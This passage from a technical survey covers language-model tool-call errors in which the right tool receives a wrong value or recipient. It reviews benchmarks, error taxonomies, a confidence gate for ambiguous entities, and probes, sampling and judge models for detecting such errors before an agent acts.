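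Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors and the related task vectors, and applied them to prompts without examples. They counted only sentences the model had answered correctly with examples. For finding the negation word, the vectors recovered up to about 90% of correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. For scope, they recovered between 0% and 50%. The vectors also did poorly when the answer was a single word, so answer length can't fully explain the low recovery for scope, though long answers may be harder to trigger with one vector.

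The models had to mark negation in sentences from product and service reviews, rather than follow instructions that contained it. If instructions cause the same difficulty, a model could notice a "not" but misjudge which words it applies to. For example, a model told "do not translate the names or shorten the quotations" might leave the names alone but shorten the quotations.

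## Tool calls with the right tool and the wrong value or recipient

A language model uses outside software through *tool calls*. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a *schema* that describes what the tool does, which parameters it takes and what form each value must have. The model writes the name of a tool and a value for each parameter, and the software checks the call and runs it.

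Suppose a user wants a translation sent to Alex Chen in Legal, and the company directory also lists an Alex Chen in Sales. Here is a shortened schema for the sending tool:

```json
{
  "name": "send_document",
  "parameters": {
    "recipient_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^E[0-9]{4}$"},
    "document_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^D[0-9]{4}$"}
  },
  "required": ["recipient_id", "document_id"]
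}
```

The model writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_document",
  "arguments": {"recipient_id": "E1024", "document_id": "D0387"}
}
```

The call passes every check in the schema because the tool exists, both required parameters are present, and both values have the right type and pattern. But the translation goes to the wrong person, because E1024 is the employee number of the Alex Chen in Sales. The Alex Chen in Legal is E1042.

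A stricter schema that listed every valid employee number would help only a little. It would stop the model from inventing a number, but E1024 would still be on the list. Requiring the department as a separate parameter would do more, because the software could then reject a call that combined E1024 with "Legal". In one audit of failed tool calls, only 2.1% broke the schema.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

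A benchmark can catch a wrong value because it includes the accepted answers. The standard test of this kind is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its checker turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its parameters and their values. The checker can then compare each part with those answers without running the call.

According to *bfcl guide*, a set of study notes on the leaderboard, the checker examines a call's structure first, then its types, then its values. The type check allows some tolerance, such as accepting a whole number in place of a decimal, and the value check ignores spaces and common differences in punctuation. Structural failures include both calling the wrong function, which is a task error, and leaving out a parameter.

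According to the notes, the checker can also miss a wrong value, such as a city in the wrong country. Since the checker compares values, this should happen only when the accepted answer is too vague. If the accepted answer is "London", the checker accepts that value whether it refers to the city in England or the one in Ontario. For some tests, the leaderboard also runs the call and compares the result with the expected one, which catches calls that look right but fail when run.

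The published scores are broken down by type of test, so they don't show how often a model chose the wrong function or gave the wrong value. For example, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed GLM-4.6 at 72.4% overall in April 2026. The model scored 87.6% on one set of calls checked by syntax tree, 68.0% on tasks with several turns and 55.7% on tasks that need memory.

Models with similar success rates can make different errors. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and travel. GPT-4 completed 73% of the requests and GPT-4o 70%. But GPT-4o's calls had wrong values twice as often (12% versus 6%), and it did much worse at making all the calls that a request needed (59% versus 84%).

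Forcing calls into a fixed format doesn't solve this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports results from one part of the Berkeley leaderboard. Models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

A benchmark can instead report separate scores for different parts of a call. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, score the choice of tool, the format, and each combination of tool, parameter and value. The call to the wrong Alex would get full marks for tool and format, but only one of its two combinations would match. These scores are more informative than one success score, but they can still make a serious error look small. If the tool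 had eight parameters and only the recipient was wrong, seven combinations would match. Scoring each role separately avoids this by keeping the recipient error out of an average with the other parameters.

### What researchers count as a wrong value

Most classifications of tool-calling errors have no category that exactly matches binding errors. Kokane and colleagues use seven categories: too few calls, repeated calls, invented functions, invented parameter names, values of the wrong type, wrong values, and calls in an invalid format. In their example of a wrong value, a user asked for jokes in the category "food", and GPT-3.5 called the right function with the category "workplace".

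Before running a call, Kokane and colleagues' software checks the format, function name, parameter names and types, and gives the model feedback on what to correct. The software gives no feedback on values, so in the jokes example GPT-3.5 would get jokes about work. Kokane and colleagues also found that some models tended to ignore optional parameters, such as the sorting order or a limit on results, so the tool used its defaults. If the user asked for a particular order, ignoring that parameter is a binding error, much like answering in English by default.

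ToolScan has no category for calls to a tool that exists but doesn't suit the task. When a model picked the wrong one of two similar patent-search functions, Kokane and colleagues classified the error as too few calls. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether wrong values are more common than wrong tools.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked only at parameters. Three annotators studied calls by ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and refined their categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They ended up with five:

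- **Missing information.** The model leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- **Redundant information.** The model adds a restriction that the user didn't mention, such as a limit on the number of results.
- **Hallucinated name.** The model uses a parameter that doesn't exist.
- **Specification mismatch.** The value has the wrong type, range or format.
- **Task deviation.** The value doesn't match what the user asked for.

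In one example, a user asks about Australia, and the tool requires an abbreviation for the region. If the model writes "Australia", it has the right country in the wrong format, and the call fails with an error message. This is a specification mismatch. If the model writes "US", which is a task deviation, the tool returns results for the wrong country and no error message.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tools that change over time. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. The paper classes a wrong value as an "execution error" and counts it separately from an unsuitable tool choice or a syntax violation. After several rounds of changes to the tools, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, while unsuitable tool choices and syntax violations did not become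 much more common.

One case shows how a small change in a schema can lead to a wrong value. A user asked which high-speed trains ran from Beijing to Shanghai on a Wednesday morning. With the original tool, the model searched by city and found all the trains. A new version of the tool still accepted city names, but its description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The model then looked up codes and searched only between two stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although it had used the right tool with valid values.

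Such changes are common. Liu and colleagues examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong values from unsuitable tools, but also counts values in the wrong format as wrong. The table shows how the four classifications treat the same errors.

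| Error | Kokane and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid value that doesn't match the request | Argument value | Task deviation | Execution error | Parameter value |
| Value of the wrong type | Argument type | Specification mismatch | Syntax violation | Parameter value |
| Required parameter missing | Argument value | Missing information | Syntax violation | Parameter key |
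| Parameter that doesn't exist | Argument name | Hallucinated name | Syntax violation | Parameter key |
| Existing but unsuitable tool | None | None | Tool misalignment | Tool selection |

The categories "task deviation" and "execution error" come closest to binding errors. ToolScan's "argument value" errors also include calls with no value.

### Wrong values compared with wrong tools

Early agents often gave tools the wrong arguments. In *ToolQA* (2023), an agent based on GPT-3.5 answered questions using tools such as databases and a Python interpreter. Wrong arguments were its most common error, accounting for 45% of 377 failures on easy questions and 48% of 436 failures on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues give similar figures, 44% and 48%, as the share of user requests that have parameter problems. These figures probably come from *ToolQA*, in which case they overstate the problem, because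 *ToolQA*'s percentages are shares of failures rather than of all questions.

Huang and colleagues counted wrong tools and wrong values separately for four models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, on samples from four benchmarks. The table shows the totals. "Wrong tool" includes both unsuitable and invented tools.

| Benchmark | Wrong tool | Wrong parameter name | Wrong value | Wrong values as a share of errors |
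|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 3 | 312 | 0 | 44 | 12% |
| T-Eval | 149 | 15 | 116 | 41% |
| NESTFUL | 84 | 77 | 91 | 36% |
| API-Bank (three models) | 16 | 2 | 41 | 69% |

The API-Bank row leaves out Qwen2.5-72B because two of its numbers look like a copying error. They are identical to another model's numbers on the Berkeley leaderboard and far from the other models' numbers on API-Bank.

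How often a failed call has the right tool and a wrong value, rather than the wrong tool, evidently depends on the test. The Berkeley tasks in this comparison have many steps and turns, so a model can more easily call a tool that doesn't fit the current step. In NESTFUL, the output of one call becomes the input of another, which creates more opportunities to pass on a wrong value.

These percentages also differ from the conditional error rate, the share of calls with the right tool that have a wrong argument. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives figures closer to this rate. It reports how often models chose the right tool and how often they identified the right set of parameters on RoTBench, a set of 105 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.3% on tool choice and 67.6% on parameter identification.

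When Claude chose the right tool, it chose the wrong set of parameters about 19% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4.1-mini and 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures assume that a case with the wrong tool also counts as a failure on parameters, as the scores suggest. They cover only the choice of which parameters to fill in, so they don't count wrong values.

The same experiments suggest that errors in choosing a tool and errors in identifying its parameters need different remedies. Lee and colleagues renamed tools and parameters to match the names that a model would itself produce from their descriptions. In single-turn tests of four small models, this raised tool selection accuracy by 5.7 to 10.5 percentage points, but parameter identification accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.9 points.

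Newer models can also need several attempts to find the right values. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents in text-based escape rooms with unfamiliar tools. For some of the tools, agents could work out every value from information they had at the start. After each failed call, they also saw which values were wrong. In the easiest rooms, the most efficient models needed fewer than two attempts per tool, while GPT-5 needed nearly five. In rooms with 20 linked tools and items, the averages for 11 models ranged from 2.4 to 6.5 attempts. An agent can correct a wrong value in an escape room by trying again, but another attempt doesn't undo the harm of emailing the wrong person.

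### Wrong entities in sixty office tasks

The study by Suresh Babu and Indukuri isolates entity binding failures, in which an agent picks the right tool but the wrong person, file or other entity. If an action needs several entities, one wrong choice counts as a failure. For each mention in the request, the study defines a candidate set of every entity the mention could plausibly refer to. The set for "Alex Chen" might contain two employees, while adding "in Legal" might narrow it to one. A mention is ambiguous if more than one candidate remains after the agent has considered all available information.

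The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Each task came with an instruction, a set of tools and a simulated office with details such as owners, dates and file versions. They tested five models: two from Amazon's Nova family, two from Anthropic's Claude family (Opus and Sonnet), and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did every task once with each of six methods, for 300 runs per method and 1,800 in total.

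| Method | How it works | Right action | Wrong entity | Asked or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model sees everything and acts | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic filter | The model sees only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Causal filter | The model sees only tools that the next step needs | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Entity retrieval | The model also gets a list of candidate entities | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
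| Confidence gate | The model acts only if one candidate is clearly best | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Entity gate with provenance | The model must also record its evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

No run used the wrong tool, so a test that scored only the choice of tool would have given every method 100%. Filtering the tools barely helped, as expected, since the model was already choosing the right one. Entity retrieval didn't help, perhaps because the direct method already gave the model the full list of entities.

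With the direct method, models always chose the wrong entity when the right one depended on timing, such as which of several calendar events the user meant. They were wrong 20% of the time when people shared a name or when the same project appeared in several systems. They made no errors when a request had only one plausible target, or when the difficulty came from document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

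In *truly ambiguous* tasks, the user did not give enough information to identify one target. For example, a user asked to delete an old launch plan when there were several. The only safe response was to ask which one, so the study counted any action as an error. The first four methods required the model to act, so the direct method had a 100% error rate on these tasks.

The published percentages fit a set with five truly ambiguous tasks, eight timing tasks, and 13 tasks with shared names or several systems. The direct method's 78 errors would then consist of 25 on the ambiguous tasks, 40 on the timing tasks, and 13 on the rest. Nearly a third of the errors would therefore come from tasks where the only right response was to ask a clarifying question. Without those tasks, the error rate would be 53 out of 275, or 19%.

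The eight timing tasks account for half of all the errors. Oddly, all five models failed all eight, often by rescheduling an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself. The models may share a weakness with dates and events, or the intended event may have been less obvious than Suresh Babu and Indukuri assumed. They acknowledge that annotators could disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

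They also warn that their figures are not estimates of how often deployed agents choose the wrong entity. The error rate depends on the mix of tasks, and typical office requests are probably ambiguous less often than the test tasks. But each test task required only one decision, and in a longer job an early mistake can carry over into later steps.

### A gate between choosing a tool and running it

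The last two methods in the table use a gate that blocks a tool call until its entities are clear. It works in five steps:

1. **Required entities.** Each tool has a list of the entities it needs. An email tool needs a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. **Candidate retrieval.** For each mention in the request, the system finds every plausible entity. It includes doubtful candidates, since a later step can rule them out.
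3. **Confidence.** The system gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1.
4. **Provenance.** The system records the evidence for its choice, such as a department, a date or a recent message.
5. **Acting or asking.** The call runs only if every required entity is clear. Otherwise, the agent asks the user or defers the action.

An entity is clear if its score *s*₁ passes two tests, where *s*₂ is the score of the next-best candidate:

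*s*₁ > *τ* and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *δ*

The first test rejects weak matches and the second rejects near-ties. Suppose the minimum score *τ* is 0.8 and the minimum gap *δ* is 0.2. If the user writes "Alex Chen", the employee in Legal might score 0.85 and the one in Sales 0.82. The higher score passes the first test, but the gap of 0.03 fails the second, so the agent asks which one the user means. If the user adds "in Legal", the scores might change to 0.95 and 0.10. Both tests then pass, and the agent sends the message.

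In the experiment, the researchers implemented the gate with prompts that told the model to compare the candidates and act only if one was well supported. They used no calibrated scores or thresholds, so the results don't show which thresholds would work best or whether a model's confidence is accurate enough to use with a threshold. Probes on the model's activations could be another source of scores.

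The gate checks entities but not other arguments, so a wrong language, date or word limit would pass. The check on required entities, as defined, compares only their types. If a tool takes two people, such as an employee and that employee's new manager, a call with the two swapped could pass.

The confidence gate avoided 78 wrong actions but left many tasks unfinished. It completed 95 of its 300 runs correctly, compared with 222 for the direct method. The gate with provenance completed only 78 runs.

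Most of these interruptions were avoidable in principle. The confidence gate asked or deferred in 205 runs, only 25 of them on ambiguous tasks. In the other 180, or 60% of all runs, the researchers had marked one target as correct. The study reports no unnecessary questions because it counts only questions about requests with a single plausible target. This leaves out questions about two similar files, even when the date in the request shows which one the user means.

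All 95 actions the confidence gate allowed were correct, compared with 74% for the direct method, so the gate could identify a set of safe cases, although it asked far too often in the rest. That accuracy is better evidence that the gate is useful than the 0% wrong-entity error rate in the table, which a gate that always asked would also have achieved.

Whether the confidence gate is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong action does. If a finished task scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0, the gate gives a higher total score when each wrong action subtracts more than about 1.6 (the 42.3-point loss in completed tasks divided by the 26.0-point reduction in errors). Opening the wrong file might do less harm than that, but deleting it would usually do more. This calculation probably underestimates the gate's value, because each run ended when the agent asked a question. In practice,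 the user could answer and the agent could finish the task.

### Guessing instead of asking

Without a gate, models often fill gaps in a request by guessing. Albayaydh and colleagues describe NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test of tool use with unclear instructions. When a request lacked a required value, models tended to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it. One explanation is that training models to predict the next token encourages them to continue with something plausible.

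In a similar test, Xiong and colleagues took 600 sets of correct tool calls for each of four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA), removed either the first or the last parameter value from the user's request, and ran the model again. The models gave values that no longer matched the original task in 42% to 59% of cases, and left out a needed parameter in only 3% to 10%.

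Some of the deviation in argument values is ordinary variation between runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini gave deviating values in about 20% of cases even when the only change was to the style of the names in a tool's output, which should hardly matter. Removing a value from the request had a much larger effect. The values the models then guessed are not strictly binding errors, since they could often no longer find the right value.

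Models could sometimes still find a missing value. If the code "ja" is removed from "Japanese language (ja)", the model can infer it from the word "Japanese". Models also sometimes called another tool to look up the missing information. An agent should therefore try to find a value before asking the user for it, since a question about something in the company directory wastes the user's time.

Wrong values can also come from a tool's documentation. When Xiong and colleagues changed the data types listed there, 21% to 24% of cases had values in the wrong form. In three of the four models, 38% to 49% had values that no longer matched the request, although the user's wording had not changed. Asking the user would not help, because the request was already clear.

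Agents can't reliably correct a wrong call afterwards. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered from 17% to 54% of its errors, depending on the benchmark. These figures cover all kinds of error. Recovery is probably harder when a value is wrong but valid, because the tool returns no error message.

A simple rule can balance the costs of guessing and asking. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best candidate is right, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *q* the cost of a question. The agent should ask when

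(1 − *p*) × *C* > *q*

If answering a question takes the user one minute and correcting an email sent to the wrong person takes an hour, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure of the recipient. If opening the wrong file wastes only two minutes, the agent should ask only when it is less than 50% sure of the file. A single confidence threshold for all tools will therefore make the agent ask too often before opening files or too rarely before sending emails.

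Suresh Babu and Indukuri similarly classify reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending or updating as high, and deleting or cancelling as critical. They also recommend questions that name the candidates and the difference between them. "Do you mean Alex Chen in Legal or Alex Chen in Sales?" is easier to answer than "Which Alex?", especially if the user doesn't know there are two.

An agent that is confident but wrong won't ask the user, even if the rule is accurate in other cases. A *confirmation prompt* can catch this error because it shows the user the planned action regardless of the agent's confidence. The prompt has to include the detail that distinguishes the candidates. In the example at the start of this section, "Send to Alex Chen in Sales?" would reveal the mistake, but "Send to Alex Chen?" would not. Users may stop reading the prompts if they appear before every action, so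 it is best to use them only for actions that are hard to undo.

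## Detecting a binding error before the agent acts

An agent that has chosen the wrong recipient does no harm until it sends the message. A detector could catch the error before then by examining either the model's activations or just the request and the proposed call.

### When the activations hold the right value

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested whether a model that gives a wrong value still holds the right one. They used 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, such as a role and its task. After 64 random tokens, the model had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so the models couldn't have learned them in training.

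They then trained a linear probe to predict the right task from the residual stream at the end of the question. They kept 200 of each run's 600 prompts for testing and used the other 400 to train the probe and choose its layer.

On prompts that the model got wrong, the probe gave the right task 32% of the time on average, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight tasks at random. The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few errors to measure. Results ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 65% in OPT-1.3B. The activations therefore often held a binding that the model didn't use, but the probe was also wrong in about two-thirds of the errors.

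A probe might score above chance by detecting which tasks are in the prompt, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the same list and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. Accuracy averaged about 50%, and the probes beat this baseline on 15 of the 16 models. Because the control includes questions that the models answered correctly, it shows that the probe responds to bindings in general but doesn't show that it does so on every error.

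The probe was trained on 400 labelled prompts, while the models were given no worked examples, so the probe may simply have made better use of weak information.

### Disagreement as a warning

The probe's confidence alone says little about whether the answer is right, since the probe can be confident about a different task from the one the model gives. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore used a signed score:

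*c* = *p* × (2 · [probe = output] − 1)

Here *p* is the probe's confidence, and the square bracket is 1 if the probe and the model agree and 0 if they don't. If the probe is 90% confident, the score is 0.9 when they agree and −0.9 when they disagree. The lowest scores mark the most likely errors.

The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

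| Signed score compared with | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the model's top two answers | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Predictive entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The signed score did not clearly beat entropy, which needs no probe. But entropy can only flag an answer as doubtful, while the probe also provides a candidate replacement.

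### Steering towards the probe's reading

To test whether that replacement could change the answer, the researchers steered eight of the models. For each task *c*, they averaged the activations over training prompts where *c* was correct, which gave a vector *μ*(*c*). If the model was about to give task *e* and the probe indicated task *d*, they changed the activation *h* at the end of the question:

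new *h* = *h* + 0.5 × ‖*h*‖ × (*μ*(*d*) − *μ*(*e*)) ÷ ‖*μ*(*d*) − *μ*(*e*)‖

The method changed nothing when *d* and *e* were the same, so it never used the correct answer. These runs had six pairs per prompt and 256 tokens of code-like filler.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% |
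| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average. Random directions of the same length repaired only 2% to 18% of errors, so the choice of direction mattered. But most of the gain came from models that were poor at the task. The two most accurate models gained 2 points or less, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the method made about one correct answer wrong for every two errors it repaired. An agent would do better to ask the user when there is a disagreement.

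Writing the probe's reading into the prompt before the question also raised accuracy, by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while a wrong task in the same format lowered it by 9.6. Unlike the restatements that Karim and colleagues tested, this method doesn't require anyone to know the correct pair in advance. DeepSeek-Coder gained 41 points from the prompt and only 4 from steering, so a model may make good use of a value repeated in the prompt even when changing one activation has little effect.

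The probe mostly failed when a later instruction replaced the binding, or when the binding held only inside a stated region of the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, it recovered the right value in 31% and 28% of these errors, respectively, which is close to guessing. Explaining the replacement rule in the prompt didn't make the model more accurate. Such a detector would probably miss the error if a user first names Alex and then changes the recipient to Priya, or sets a word limit for just one section. The experiment used artificial lists and one-token answers, and Ravulapalli and colleagues say the next test should be on a real agent's work.

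### Errors that resisted correction

Two earlier studies found that probes could detect errors but that steering could not reliably correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then steered along the probe's direction at six strengths, but no setting corrected any wrong answer in any model. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its answer was also a better predictor of errors than the probe (for Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for confidence and 0.67 for the probe). The probe's one advantage was that it could warn of an error before the model wrote anything.

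In the other study, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards, but a probe distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged.

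The probe's score may overstate how much information about hazards the model encoded. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

The type of steering direction may explain part of the difference from the binding study. A general direction from "wrong" to "right" does not specify which answer is right, and a model may not know the answer to a trivia question. With name-task pairs, the answer is in the prompt, and the researchers steered towards a specific value. This explanation is less convincing for the patient cases, where a response only had to recognise the hazard. No one has yet tested these methods on each other's tasks.

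### Probes for wrong tool calls

Real tool calls contain several arguments, and many values have more than one token. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes on calls from 18 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, and the leaderboard's checker sorted the wrong calls into six classes:

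- output that the checker couldn't parse
- an argument of the wrong type
- an invented tool or parameter name
- an unnecessary call
- a missing parameter
- a plausible but wrong value.

The last class is the closest to a binding error. After the researchers dropped the four least accurate models, wrong values made up about 41% of all errors in the other 14.

The probes used the activation at the last token of the finished call, whereas a probe in the next section reads a call parameter before the model writes it. The AUROC was above 0.80 for most models and layers. It averaged about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with about 8 billion. The best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the network.

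Yeats and colleagues compared the probes with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the tokens in the call were under the model, on average. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the largest. One doubtful name may have little effect on this average if the rest of the call is predictable brackets and parameter names.

To see whether the probes worked on unfamiliar errors, the researchers trained them on three error classes and tested them on the other three. The AUROC was still above 0.75 for many models, which suggests that the probes detect something more general than one kind of mistake, such as a malformed call.

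These results are less informative about wrong values specifically, because each model's test set of 225 calls would include only about 13 of them on average. A larger experiment used about 35,800 requests from a dataset called Glaive and five models of about 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC for wrong values was above 0.9, slightly below the figure for all errors together. But when the researchers trained a wrong-value probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC peaked at only 0.70 to 0.75. An old probe may therefore work less well after an agent is given new tools.

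In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to detect wrong tool calls from the last-layer activations of three models. The classifiers combined activations from the tool's name, the arguments and the end of the call. The researchers labelled a call wrong if either the tool or an argument differed from the reference, so the results don't separate task errors from binding errors.

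The classifiers were right about 86% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Most calls were correct, so these figures overstate how well the classifiers detect errors. For Qwen, labelling every call correct would have been right 83% of the time, more often than the classifier was. The classifiers caught 53% of the wrong calls for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Llama and 62% for Qwen.

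Asking the model three times and checking whether the calls agreed did better on most measures than Healy and colleagues' method. It caught 79% of wrong calls for GPT-OSS and 73% for Llama, though only 45% for Qwen, and it almost never flagged a correct call. Healy and colleagues say their method has higher recall, but the recall they compare is an average over correct and wrong calls. The comparison is also rough because the published scores for Llama and Qwen imply different error rates for the two methods.

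*T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks only the choice of tool, not the arguments. It combines the model's uncertainty with a direction in the model's activations for "this tool does not fit". In one of the paper's examples, a model used a body-mass-index calculator to find the area of a triangle. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the method stopped 52% of the calls made when no tool fitted, but also blocked 5% of the calls that the request needed. A message to the wrong Alex would probably pass, because the email tool fits the request.

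### Likelihood and repeated sampling

Users of commercial models can't normally read activations, but they can run a request several times, and some providers also report token probabilities. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared both kinds of evidence on eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The likelihood score adds up the improbability of each token *yₜ* in the call:

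score = −Σ log *P*(*yₜ* | prompt and earlier tokens)

For repeated sampling, the researchers drew ten calls and measured how much the calls varied. When the model had only one tool to choose from, most errors had to be in the arguments, and the likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for repeated sampling. Across all request types, the figures were 0.76 and 0.72. Ten extra runs therefore gave no clear advantage over the probabilities from a single run, although sampling worked better when the researchers grouped calls by their parsed contents, ignoring differences such as spacing.

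A more basic weakness of repeated sampling is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If it always confuses a product launch with an internal meeting about the launch, an error from the office tasks described earlier, all ten runs will pick the wrong event. Sampling works better when the model is uncertain and its choice varies from run to run.

### Checking values with a second model

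A second model can check whether each value in a tool call follows from the request and the earlier steps. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this role on three sets of tool calls. The wrong calls used the right tool with at least one wrong value, so the results are unusually direct evidence on binding errors.

The researchers gave their judges a shortened history, with each earlier tool result cut to 1,000 characters, as often happens in deployed agents. Seven judges rejected many correct values because the supporting text had been cut. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values. At these thresholds, on one set, the judges accepted correct values from the cut text 56 to 81 percentage points less often than correct values still in the history.

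Restoring the history largely fixed this where the source had been cut. But judges also often rejected correct default values that the user hadn't mentioned, even though they were visible in the tool's schema. The judges seemed to rely more on finding text that stated the expected value than on working it out.

The researchers therefore had another model read the full history and write down the expected value *without seeing the proposed one*. The judge then used this note as a reference. The table compares this method with *source tracing*, in which a model sees the proposed value and quotes the parts of the history it identifies as the source. The figures are AUROCs for individual arguments.

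| Judge | Evidence | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Shortened history | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plus traced source | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plus expected value | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Shortened history | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Plus traced source | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Plus expected value | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

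Source tracing helped the larger judge on ComplexFuncBench, which has long tool results, but barely helped elsewhere. One reason may be that a value can have a source and still be wrong. If an agent sends a translation to the wrong Alex Chen, E1024 in Sales, a tracer will still find E1024 in the company directory. *CAST* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a critic to accept only values that appear word for word in permitted sources. Under that rule, the critic would accept E1024 but reject a correct language code inferred from the word "Japanese".

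A better check also requires evidence that the value belongs in that role. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) introduced the tracing method that Ma and colleagues tested. It borrows a distinction from database research between *where-provenance*, the place a value came from, and *why-provenance*, the set of records that justify it. E1024 has a source in the directory, but the department listed there contradicts the request.

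An independently written reference can be wrong too. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in a reference with a wrong one, judges accepted wrong values 20 to 58 percentage points more often on the two sets with real model errors. If the second model misreads the request as the agent did, the judge will probably approve the error. Hiding the agent's value at least prevents the second model from copying it. When the second model could see the value under test, it named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often as when it could not.

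Another approach gives the judge an alternative call to compare. *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) includes a rule for outdated arguments. If a call uses a value from earlier in the conversation, but the latest message contains exactly one different value of the same type, the system swaps in the new value and has a verifier compare the two calls. This could catch a message that still goes to Alex after the user has named Priya.

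On 159 tasks, the full system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 45.3% to 58.5%, but none of that gain came from correcting an argument. Across these tasks and a later set of similar size, the system rescued 37 tasks, each after removing an unrequested action that undid an earlier step. The verifier accepted every alternative it received. The rule for outdated arguments is plausible, but there is no evidence that it helps.

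### Changing one argument at a time

A *minimal pair* is two requests that differ in one detail. To test whether an agent binds the recipient correctly, one could ask it to draft, but not send, a message to "Alex Chen in Legal", then repeat the request with "Alex Chen in Sales". Only the recipient should differ between the drafts.

| What changes in the call | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the recipient | The agent used the department to choose the recipient |
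| Nothing | The agent ignored the department |
| Only the document | The agent attached the detail to the wrong role |
| The recipient and the document | The agent did not keep the two arguments separate |

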